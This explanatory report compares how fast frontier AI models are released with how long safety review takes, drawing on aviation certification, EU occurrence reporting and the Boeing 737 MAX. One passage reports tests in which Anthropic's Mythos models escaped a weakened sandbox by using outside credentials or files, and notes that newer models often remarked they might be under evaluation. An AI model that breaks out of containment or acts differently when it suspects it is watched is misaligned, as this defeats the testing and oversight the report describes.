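# Frontier AI release schedules and the pace of safety review

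## How fast models change and how long safety review takes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models and offer them to the public and to businesses. Company staff, government institutes and independent testers examine the models for dangers before and after release. They check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether its safeguards can be bypassed, and whether it behaves in ways nobody intended. This work takes time, and newer models soon follow the one being tested.

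An aviation authority may spend years approving an aircraft design, but the aircraft then flies for decades in much the same form, so the review is short relative to the period it covers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) names aviation and clinical trials as fields where mandatory disclosure, independent audit and incident reporting keep information reliable when private incentives would not. Whether such arrangements can work for frontier models depends partly on how fast the models change and how long review takes, and comparing the two requires defined terms.

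A version is one fixed state of a model in service, including its safeguards and settings. A new release or an update makes a new version. Release cadence is the time between one version and the next, from one developer or across the industry. A review cycle is the time from a trigger (an application, an incident, a new version) to a reviewed conclusion that someone can act on. A worrying test score in a log file does not complete a review cycle until someone has reviewed it and reached a conclusion that a company can use to decide whether to restrict the model or leave it alone.

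The definition of a model version should include its safeguards, because they change what a user can get from the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified. A test of one product is therefore a poor guide to how the other will respond to a request for a working exploit.

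### How long a model stays in the lead

A convenient measure for the industry as a whole is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch identified every model that outscored all earlier ones when it was released, and counted the days until the next such model appeared. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Counting that change, the lead changed hands 17 times through June 2026, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks. No leader after GPT-4 lasted 100 days; OpenAI's o1 came closest, with 98.

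The mean time a model held the lead was 49 days, the same as the median. Sixteen leading models were replaced in the 784 days between 29 February 2024 and 23 April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead.

The seven-week figure is uncertain and probably somewhat low. Epoch counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one well inside the margin of error, and says several stays at the top would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. It also refits the whole index as new tests and models come in, and with margins this small the leader can depend on which version of the scores is used. In June 2026, ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. On those scores, GPT-5.5 Pro had led for 47 days. But the table Epoch published with its count of 17 leaders still has GPT-5.5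 Pro ahead, by 161.29 to 161.00, with ranges of uncertainty that overlap almost entirely. By 16 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166.

### One developer's releases, June to November 2026

The lead on an index is a poor measure of how often any single company changes its products. Anthropic dates its launches, so its releases in the second half of 2026 are fairly easy to reconstruct. It launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for its apps date Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to 1 September, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same date. Later entries date Sonnet 5.5 to 28 September and place the cheaper Haiku 5.5 after it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date the newest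 pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to 9 November. The launch dates of the two Opus models can be inferred from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which sets each model's earliest retirement one year after its launch.

| Date (2026) | Release | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | – |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 45 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 39 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 21 |
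| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| October or early November | Haiku 5.5 | exact day uncertain |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 42 since Sonnet 5.5 |

The seven launch dates in the table span 153 days, with an average gap of 25.5 days. The exact date of Haiku 5.5 doesn't affect this average, but any launch missing from the table would lower it. Anthropic's most capable line, Fable and Mythos, moved more slowly, with 84 days between 5 and 5.1 and 69 days between 5.1 and 5.2, an average of 76.5. The Opus line took 57 days to go from Opus 4.8, which Epoch dates to 28 May, to Opus 5, and then 60 days to reach Opus 5.5.

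### Why the counts differ

Epoch's count of leading models since February 2024 shows a new leader about every seven weeks. Anthropic's launches from June to November 2026 came eleven weeks apart on average if only Fable and Mythos are counted, and less than four weeks apart if all models are. These figures are all correct, but they count different things. The leader changes only when a company's release beats everyone else's, so Epoch's count omits many releases. Epoch's model table dates at least eleven releases from nine developers to April 2026, but only OpenAI's release of 23 April changed the leader. Counting one company's flagships suits a customer who always buys that company's best model, but a testing team that must examine everything the company ships has to plan around all launches, including small models.

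Even a full list of launches misses some versions. Each joint launch of Fable and Mythos counts as two versions because their safeguards differ, so the seven launch dates above cover ten versions. The announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page also show that, between the launches of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, access to the model was lost and later restored, and a change to its biology safeguards reduced false alarms. The safeguard change created a new version under the same name, so a tester who had mapped which biology questions Fable 5 blocked would have had to redo at least part of that work.

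Google has done something similar with dated builds. Epoch's table lists April, June and September 2025 builds of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with index scores of 140.6, 140.3 and 143.2.

Settings can change with even less notice. Tech Trenches, a blog by a developer sharply critical of Anthropic, reports that on 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding tool, from high to medium. Reasoning effort governs how much work a model does before it answers. According to the blog, Anthropic announced the change only inside the product and kept the lower default until 7 April. This is one unhappy customer's account, and the dates need checking against the company's records. If they are right, users spent 34 days on a version that doesn't appear in any list of model launches.

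Benchmark scores also change on their own schedule. Dave and colleagues built a simulation of the market for AI evaluation in which each company's published score is its best result so far, so the score changes only when a model beats that company's earlier best. A cadence figure calculated from these scores measures the time between benchmark improvements. It misses releases that score no higher or that change only the safeguards.

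### Review time in units of model turnover

The table below divides the length of each review step by 49 days to express it in leaders' tenures. The lengths correspond to four steps in aviation: reporting an occurrence, a first analysis, a full analysis and the approval of a new airliner design. The other columns divide the same lengths by Anthropic's two cadences and by the service life of one of its older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

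| Review step | Leader's tenure (49 days) | Any Anthropic launch (25.5 days) | Fable and Mythos line (76.5 days) | Service life of Sonnet 4.5 (427 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 30 days | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| Three months | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Five years | 37 | 72 | 24 | 4.3 |

A 72-hour step is shorter than every one of these periods and a five-year approval is longer than all of them, so the choice of divisor does not matter for either. During a five-year approval, about 37 models would have led the index while the authority was still reviewing the first. The choice does matter for the middle rows. A 30-day analysis finishes before the next change of leader but after the next Anthropic launch, and a three-month analysis finishes late by every measure except the last.

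The last column shows that a model stays in use after it loses the lead. This is the main reason not to read too much into the other columns. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025 and gave notice a year and a day later that it would retire the model on 30 November 2026. That is 427 days after release, nearly nine times the typical tenure at the top of the index. The newer models each have at least a year of availability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page labels Fable 5 "Legacy", but the company kept offering it alongside Fable 5.1 at the same price. New products also use older models. For example, when Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8, a model from May, answers instead, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains. A flaw found in Opus 4.8 in November would therefore also affect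 the newest product.

The division also counts a finding as worthless once a successor appears, but some findings carry over, to varying degrees. In one test, Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems, and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A November report on Mythos 5 would have identified the kind of behaviour to look for in Mythos 5.2, but its figure for how often that behaviour occurred would have been more than twelve times too high for the newer model. The report would still have been accurate for anyone running Mythos 5, which Anthropic will not retire before June 2027.

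The drop calls for some caution because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 remarked more often than any other recent Claude model that they might be under evaluation. Anthropic concedes that this makes their conduct in real use harder to predict. A low rate is weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested.

How long a review's findings stay relevant also depends on what the reviewer studied. According to Tech Trenches, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and reported on 5 November. Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 all came out during the 85 days (1.7 tenures) between the start of the work and the report, and Fable 5.2 followed four days after the report. But METR had studied how fast capability was improving within the company, and a new model does not make that finding obsolete the way it would a verdict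 on the safety of Fable 5.

### Six monitoring functions

So far "review" has covered very different kinds of work, some of which take seconds and some months. This report uses its own division of that work into six monitoring functions, though organisations often give several of them to the same people.

- Detection is noticing that something has happened or changed: automated monitoring flags a run of prompts that ask for exploit code.
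- Triage is sorting signals by urgency: an analyst decides which of a day's thousand flags look like an attack and which like coursework.
- Finding the cause is working out why it happened: engineers trace a fall in answer quality to a changed default setting and rule out the model itself.
- Re-evaluating a new version is testing again after a change: Anthropic runs its sandbox scenarios on Mythos 5.2 as it did on Mythos 5.1.
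- Deciding whether the risk is acceptable is a judgement that someone must answer for: a company opens Fable to everyone and keeps Mythos for verified organisations.
- Correction is changing what is in service: a developer adjusts a safeguard, withdraws a version or cuts off access.

An incident normally goes through detection, triage and a search for the cause before anyone decides what to do and corrects the problem. A new version can start the cycle at re-evaluation without an incident, and a company that launches one every 25.5 days could start it this way about fourteen times a year. The periods in the table above cover different stages of the cycle. Aviation's 72 hours run from learning of an occurrence to reporting it, with no time allotted for explaining it, while the three months are mostly for finding the cause.

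## How aviation approves designs and analyses occurrences

Before a new airliner may carry passengers, an aviation authority must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The authority stays involved after approval because some faults appear only when hundreds of aircraft are flying. The work of keeping an approved aircraft safe through its service life is called continuing airworthiness, and much of it depends on occurrence reports. Pilots, mechanics and controllers report safety-related events, and their employers and the authorities analyse them. Approval takes years and analysing an occurrence can take months, but an authority can ground an aircraft type within a day.

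### What fills the years before approval

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says a new aircraft type can take five to nine years to certify. An amended type certificate, which covers a changed version of an approved design, typically takes three to five years; the Boeing 737 MAX took about five. Under US regulations, as published online by CustomsMobile, an application for a transport aircraft stays effective for five years and any other application for three. The FAA can approve a longer period if the applicant shows at the outset that design, development and testing will require it.

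The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases of aircraft certification. The process starts when the manufacturer briefs the agency on the aircraft and applies for two certificates, one for the design and one for production. The agency then decides the certification basis, the set of rules that this particular aircraft must meet. If existing rules don't fit a new feature, the FAA may write special conditions, grant an exemption or accept a different solution as equally safe. Next, the manufacturer drafts certification plans that state which test, analysis, inspection or simulation will show compliance with each regulation, and the FAA checks that each method is technically sound.

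While the manufacturer prepares to build the aircraft, the FAA audits its factory and quality system. The next phase is testing, which the FAA calls the most rigorous. FAA inspectors check that the prototypes match the design, since flight-testing an aircraft that differs from the drawings would prove little about the design. The manufacturer supplies engineering data and safety assessments, runs ground and flight tests under FAA oversight, and corrects any problems the tests reveal. A board confirms that the aircraft meets every requirement before the agency issues the type certificate. In the last phase, the manufacturer must show that it can keep building aircraft that conform to the approved design.

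Much of the five to nine years is the manufacturer's own engineering work rather than official review. This affects any comparison with the 49 days that a leading AI model typically stays in front. That figure excludes the months the developer spent training and testing the model, whereas the aircraft figure includes much of the equivalent work.

The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other safety staff. US law also lets the FAA delegate some of its tasks to qualified people and companies, including manufacturers, under its oversight.

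### One occurrence, from first report to final analysis

Once an aircraft is in service in the EU, Regulation 376/2014 governs what happens when something goes wrong. *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) edition of the regulation with guidance, defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected. Under Article 1, the purpose of reporting is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

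If the captain of an airliner registered in an EU country notices a flight-control malfunction, they must report it within 72 hours unless exceptional circumstances prevent this. Others have the same duty for occurrences in their own work, including people who design, build or maintain aircraft, sign them off after maintenance, control air traffic, manage safety at airports, or fuel, load, de-ice and tow aircraft. The captain's report normally goes to the airline, which then has 72 hours to pass the details to the national authority. Organisations that EASA has certified or approved report to EASA instead.

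The table gives the latest dates if everyone takes the full time allowed and the airline first hears of the malfunction from the captain.

| Step | Who must act | What starts the clock | Limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Captain | Captain becomes aware of the occurrence | 72 hours | 4 March |
| Report to the authority | Airline | Airline becomes aware of the occurrence | 72 hours | 7 March |
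| Preliminary analysis, if the airline finds a safety risk | Airline | Captain's notification | 30 days | 3 April |
| Final analysis, where required | Airline | Notification of the occurrence | Three months, in principle | 4 June |

The two 72-hour periods can therefore run one after the other, so the authority may first hear of the malfunction six days after the captain noticed it. The two analysis periods both start at notification, which leaves the airline about two months between the preliminary analysis and the final one.

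It is slightly unclear when the three months start. Article 13 counts the 30 days from notification "by the reporter", but for the final analysis it refers only to notification of the occurrence, without saying who notifies whom. EASA's *Guidance on Reporting System Compliance with Regulation (EU) 376/2014* counts from notification to the authority, which would move the last date in the example to 7 June. The same guidance also narrows the meaning of "becoming aware". For mandatory reports, the 72 hours start when someone in the organisation recognises that the event belongs to a category the law covers. For a company that designs or builds aircraft, they start when the company identifies the unsafe condition. Its engineers can therefore take three weeks to decide whether a cracked part is dangerous before the 72 hours begin.

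At the airline, one or more designated people must handle the report independently and protect the identity of whoever filed it. The stored report must include a safety risk classification, which the authority reviews, amends if necessary and endorses. Article 7 sets no deadline for that endorsement. EASA advises organisations to consider both how probable a bad outcome is and how severe it would be. For years, organisations and states could use their own methods. Arrangements for using a common European scheme have applied since 1 January 2023. They include procedures for converting scores from two older risk tools, so an airline can keep its existing method.

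The airline then examines the event, alone or with similar events, to find the hazard behind it and decide what to do about that hazard. The 30-day and three-month deadlines apply only if the airline identifies an actual or potential safety risk. By day 30 it must report to the authority any preliminary results it has and any action it plans. If the authority hears nothing, it may ask for the analysis of any occurrence it knows about.

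The authority has access to the airline's analysis and monitors its response. If it finds the response inadequate, it must ensure that the airline takes additional action. It must also alert other national authorities or EASA as soon as possible when they may need to act. Within 30 days of being entered in the national database, reports go to the European Central Repository, which stores occurrence reports from across the EU.

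In the example, the final analysis is due within 95 days of the malfunction, but the case may still be open after that. The airline must carry out its corrective action "in a timely manner", and the regulation sets no fixed deadline for the authority to judge whether the action is good enough.

### More reports, little sign of better analysis

The law has succeeded in increasing reporting. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) counts 1,125,264 reports in the central repository at the end of 2014 and 2,548,578 in 2019. Yearly additions rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. Growing traffic would have produced some of this increase anyway, but the count exceeded a forecast for a scenario without the regulation.

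It is less certain that people report everything they should. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020) found it difficult to tell how far individuals and organisations had met their legal duty to report, because most member states keep mandatory and voluntary reports together without distinguishing them. Of the 71 stakeholders the evaluators asked, 45 believed that the system collected all dangerous occurrences.

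Data quality also improved, by a crude measure. Reports became about 10% more complete, where completeness is the average share of reports with each mandatory field filled in. A field counts as filled in even if the entry is wrong. Organisations and authorities have to catch such errors through quality checks, which are mostly manual, and some organisations had no formal checking process.

The European Commission's evaluation is most discouraging on analysis. It found that organisations and authorities generally had processes for analysing occurrences, but it noted no improvement in analysis or follow-up. Many industry representatives thought 30 days too short for a preliminary analysis, and most thought three months too short for a final one, although the Commission points out that an organisation can justify an extension. These complaints, gathered through surveys, interviews and workshops,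 show that organisations struggle with the deadlines, but they do not measure how many analyses are late or never submitted.

National authorities explained that collecting and processing reports left them little time for analysis and follow-up. This is plausible given the volume. The 31 states and EASA, which all feed the repository, submitted 291,458 reports in a year, an average of roughly 9,000 each. The evaluation estimates the extra workload at about three full-time employees per member state. It also links the limited number of corrective actions by member states to high workload and to the lack of a clear legal definition of "analysis".

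The people who filed the reports could see little of this. In one workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to a report after it reached the authority. Fewer than half of the participants had taken preventive or corrective action because of an analysis, though nearly all used them for other purposes such as training.

The accident rate in the evaluation's data fell from 3.5 per million flights before the regulation to 1.3 afterwards. The Commission thinks the regulation contributed, alongside other safety measures, but draws no firm conclusion about how much.

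### The faster routes

An aviation authority can act before the final analysis is complete. It can issue an airworthiness directive, which is a binding order to inspect, change or restrict aircraft already in service. The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive and takes comments before making it final. If the danger is urgent, it can skip that step and issue an emergency directive that binds operators as soon as they receive it. After a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 on 5 January 2024, the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day that grounded aircraft with the same kind of plug until operators had inspected them.

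Nobody had yet explained the failure when the FAA gave that order. Grounding an aircraft requires weaker evidence than redesigning it, because an authority only has to suspect a serious danger and can lift the restriction later. Corrective action therefore comes before the cause is known, reversing the usual sequence, and investigators look for the cause while the aircraft is grounded. Airlines pay for the lost flights, but the authority gains time for an analysis that no one could have finished in a day.

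National authorities also have a quick route to EASA. They must pass on safety-significant information, including high-risk issues that may need immediate action. They should do so, for example, when EASA has certified the organisation responsible for a problem and that organisation either doesn't know about the occurrence or hasn't dealt with it properly.

Flight data monitoring works without anyone filing a report. Airlines collect recordings from routine flights, and software flags values outside set limits, such as too fast an approach or too hard a landing. Analysts examine the flagged flights and look for patterns across them. EASA has amended its guidance to make these programmes more effective. According to the European Commission, the European programme Data4Safety aims to combine flight data with occurrence reports, air traffic data and weather data.

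This monitoring speeds up detection more than reporting. Under EASA's guidance, when an automated system collects the data, the 72 hours allowed for reporting start only when the person responsible for the analysis detects the reportable occurrence. Software might flag a dangerous approach on the evening of the flight, but if the analyst opens the file two weeks later, the 72 hours start then. An airline with good software but too few analysts could therefore meet every deadline and still report occurrences weeks after the software flagged them.

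### Why the slow parts are slow

Every aircraft that leaves the factory must conform to the approved design, so a test on one prototype counts as evidence for the whole production run. Manufacturers can therefore justify years of testing. The same reasoning does not apply to an AI model that changes every month.

Aviation handles design changes by amending certificates, which lets engineers keep the evidence for parts they haven't changed. An amendment still typically takes three to five years. The method would be harder to apply to machine learning, where software learns its behaviour from data. An engineer who changes a landing gear can usually trace which other systems the change affects, but retraining a model may alter its answers on subjects unrelated to the reason for retraining. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that requirements may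 not fully describe how such systems behave and that the systems may be sensitive to model updates.

Pooling evidence from a fleet also takes time. At 1.3 accidents per million flights, there is one accident about every 770,000 flights, so a single airline learns little from its own accidents, and even minor events may look like isolated bad luck. Analysts need reports from many operators before they can see a pattern. EASA gives the example of a set of occurrences in which helicopters on emergency medical flights ran into high risks while landing in enclosed spaces. Together, these occurrences point to a hazard that an authority can address. At European level, the network of national analysts that studies such patterns meets only twice a year, and each of the expert groups on particular kinds of aviation meets up to three times.

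Lack of use is less of a constraint for a popular AI model, which can take part in more conversations in a day than a large airline operates flights in a year. A rare failure may therefore show up soon after release. All copies of one version also share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and developers can often reproduce a failure without waiting for it to happen again. But aviation analysts can combine reports on an aircraft type from different years, while an AI developer who combines reports across several versions may be averaging over models that behave differently.

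Most AI safety testing does not require physical trials. An aircraft manufacturer has to build an aircraft and fly it through each condition, whereas an AI developer can run many copies of a model at once. Anthropic's 1,800 sandbox scenarios needed computing time, but they did not have to wait for a runway, crew or suitable weather. Some AI tests still depend on human schedules, such as trials of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work.

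None of this solves the problem European authorities described, that too few people had time to analyse what others had reported. Faster testing could make it worse. A company that can produce a thousand test transcripts overnight still needs someone to judge which of them reveal a new danger, and the next release may arrive before that person has finished.

### EASA's proposals for machine learning in aircraft

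Aviation regulators now have to decide how their slow approval process should treat components that learn from data. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety and wants to be able to extend the framework to other parts of aviation later. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gives the consultation period as three months. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, two common ways of training a model on data, and leaves generative AI for later.

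EASA's AI rulemaking builds on earlier guidance for systems that assist people or cooperate with them, according to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. EASA classifies systems into levels by how much the human still does. At level 1, AI supports a person who acquires information or makes a decision. At level 2, the system can decide or act automatically while a human oversees it. At level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

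In June 2026 EASA opened Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper to comments for ten weeks. According to EASA, the new issue covers level 3 as well as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. The agency had published the roadmap for this programme in May 2023. Three years later it was still consulting on guidance and preparing future rules, and in that time the lead among frontier models had changed more than a dozen times. Large language models were on the agenda for its AI conference in September 2026.

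An applicant would have to document the training data as well as the finished component, because a model's behaviour depends on that data. EASA wants evidence of how the applicant collected, selected and labelled the data and whether they represent the conditions the system will meet. It also expects configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use and what has changed. The section of the AI Act behind the proposal also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime.

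After deployment, operators and authorities would then have to watch for the problems EASA lists, which include declining performance, cyber threats, misuse, incidents, unexpected behaviour and data drift. Data drift occurs when the data a system receives in service come to differ from the data it was trained on. For example, a camera system trained at a set of airports might perform worse after those airports install new lighting. An approved version can therefore become less reliable without an update, and configuration records alone would not reveal the decline.

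The effort spent qualifying an AI tool should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on its output. For tools that aviation companies use in their own work, EASA suggests that separate qualification may not be needed if someone independently verifies all of the output. If a company relies on the output in a safety-related task without that check, it should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. Avoiding separate qualification could make automated analysis easier to introduce, but checking all of the output might take as long as the work the tool was meant to save.

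Retraining can also change an approved component. EASA includes change management in the evidence that authorities should consider, so a component that the manufacturer retrained on the ground would presumably need at least some new review before it flew. A component that kept learning in service would be harder to accommodate under this process, because its behaviour could change from one flight to the next and configuration control depends on knowing exactly which version is in use.

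Frontier models rarely learn in service, because their weights usually stay fixed between releases. The difficulty would be the new releases. An authority that had to approve each of Anthropic's launches between June and November 2026 would have received seven applications in five months.

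## The Boeing 737 MAX: a fast warning, a delegated review and a long grounding

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA sent pilots a warning nine days after the first crash, and within five weeks of that crash it had estimated the risk of more. It let the MAX keep flying until after the second crash, then grounded it for 20 months.

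### From application to first flight with passengers

Boeing applied for an amended type certificate in January 2012, according to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020), which audits the FAA. The FAA granted the certificate on 8 March 2017, and a Malaysian airline flew the first passengers that May. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month inquiry. The report documents dates closely, but its judgements are those of one party's staff.

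The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down when it seems to be pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. It does this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the nose's angle to the air, so a faulty sensor could activate it in normal flight, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

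Few pilots knew that MCAS existed. At Boeing's request, the FAA had agreed in March 2016 to leave it out of the flight crew manual and in January 2017 to leave it out of the agency's own report on pilot training.

### A warning in nine days

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, with 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had activated MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. It listed the signs of a bad sensor reading and told crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves without a command from the pilots.

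The directive didn't mention MCAS, because FAA staff had named it in a draft and then removed it. Steve Dickson, who took over the agency after both crashes, said an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the long list of symptoms would not have helped pilots recognise an MCAS failure, and that the directive should have required training. Boeing sent airlines a technical description of the software on 10 November, after many had asked for one.

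Dickson later wrote that the FAA knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. When it issued the directive, he wrote, it had already decided on a design change as the permanent fix.

The official investigation took much longer. Indonesia's investigators compiled a preliminary report before anyone recovered the cockpit voice recorder, and published it on 27 November. It contained no analysis, according to a background paper from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2019). The final report came out on 25 October 2019, 361 days after the crash.

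Boeing expected to move faster. On the day of the preliminary report, one of its officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that the software fix might take about six weeks.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

On 3 December 2018, 35 days after the crash, FAA staff completed a calculation of the risk to the rest of the fleet. They used the agency's standard method for estimating future accidents from a known fault. It assumed that pilots had the emergency directive but that Boeing never fixed MCAS. The main inputs were:

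- an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft;
- a fleet lifetime of 30 years;
- a failure to respond correctly by one pilot in 100 when MCAS activated by mistake;
- the death of everyone on board in each crash, plus five people on the ground for every 100 on board.

The FAA predicted 15.4 fatal accidents and more than 2,900 deaths over the 737 MAX's lifetime, or roughly one crash every two years. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives that lifetime as about 45 years, which would mean one crash every three years.

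The pilot-response figure was the weakest input. By December, MCAS was known to have activated wrongly on two Lion Air flights. The crew of the first recovered, but the second crashed the next day. Two flights are too few to establish a failure rate, but they gave no support for 1%. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had also taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance expects pilots to react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. Boeing could find no record of telling the FAA about the test.

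The projected total of 15 crashes assumed that Boeing would never change the software. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, so it was deciding whether to accept about eight more months of flying. Spread over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, 15.4 crashes is one for every 9,400 aircraft-years (one aircraft in service for one year). If the fleet averaged about 400 aircraft until July, the chance of another crash by then would have been about 3%. This is rough arithmetic from the committee's figures, and the FAA's own calculation for the period may have been different. Still, it suggests how officials could decide to let flying continue for now despite an alarming lifetime total.

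The fleet's record pointed to a much higher risk than the FAA had estimated. About 240 aircraft were in service when the Lion Air plane crashed, 17 months after the first passenger flight. Even if all of them had flown from the start, they would have accumulated only 340 aircraft-years, with one crash. At that rate, another crash before July was slightly more likely than not. One crash is weak evidence for a rate, and the directive should have reduced the risk. But the FAA's estimate could be right only if the first crash had been very bad luck or the directive had made the aircraft many times safer.

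An FAA review board in Seattle considered the estimate on 11 December. Aerospace America reported that the agency thought the emergency directive was enough for the time being. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told the committee's staff that the software changes could wait because pilots were part of the system and the agency relied on them to respond. He also said he didn't know the details of the estimate. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

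Dickson gave another explanation at a December 2019 hearing, testifying that the FAA "really didn't know what the root cause of the accident" was when it made the estimate (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020). This is hard to reconcile with his written answer that the FAA knew about the sensor and MCAS soon after the crash. Investigators had not finished their work, but the FAA knew enough to decide that Boeing should redesign the software.

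An expert panel of the National Academies later examined the FAA's risk method and made 13 recommendations for improving it. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the agency declined to discuss the MAX estimate with the panel. The panel could therefore criticise the method but had little chance to learn how staff had chosen the MAX inputs.

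### The second crash

Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the same software, slightly more than one a day. The FAA began asking the company detailed questions about MCAS in early January 2019, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The agency's Boeing oversight office had drafted a review of the software by 8 February. The draft found no breach of the rules and recommended no corrective action, and FAA managers were still considering it when the second aircraft crashed.

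Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, with 157 people on board. The crash came 132 days after the Lion Air accident and 97 days after the risk estimate. By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA said its review gave no basis for grounding the aircraft.

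The FAA reversed its decision the next day. In a morning call, Boeing showed Bahrami overlaid data from the two flights and told him that a part from the wreckage showed the aircraft's flaps had been retracted. Flaps are the panels that extend from the wings for takeoff and landing, and MCAS works only when they are retracted. Bahrami told the acting head of the agency that they had to ground the fleet, and the agency issued the order at 3 p.m. on 13 March.

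The other authorities grounded the aircraft because two similar crashes might have had the same cause, while the FAA waited for evidence that they did. The three-day delay led to no deaths, but the agency had used the same reasoning to let flights continue since November. It had a suspected cause, an unfinished investigation and no proof that the warning to pilots was working, and it treated the remaining uncertainty as a reason to let the aircraft keep flying. After the door plug blowout in January 2024, it grounded the affected 737-9s within a day.

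### Boeing staff working for the FAA

Some of the people who checked the MAX's compliance with FAA rules worked for Boeing. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a unit of a manufacturer's employees carry out certification tasks on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members and was overseen by an FAA office with about 45 staff.

The most direct criticism concerns independence. Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 audit, found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough, and that FAA engineers had trouble balancing their own certification work with overseeing Boeing's. The House committee made a similar criticism. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020)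 lists conflicted representation among the five main factors in the committee's report, along with production pressure and a culture of concealment.

Information about MCAS also failed to reach the people who needed it. The inspector general found that FAA engineers did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. Courthouse News reports that FAA staff involved in flight testing knew about changes Boeing had made to the flight-control system during development, but the engineers responsible for certification did not. A panel from ten aviation authorities found that Boeing had given information about MCAS to separate groups in fragments, which made it hard for any of them to see what the whole system could do.

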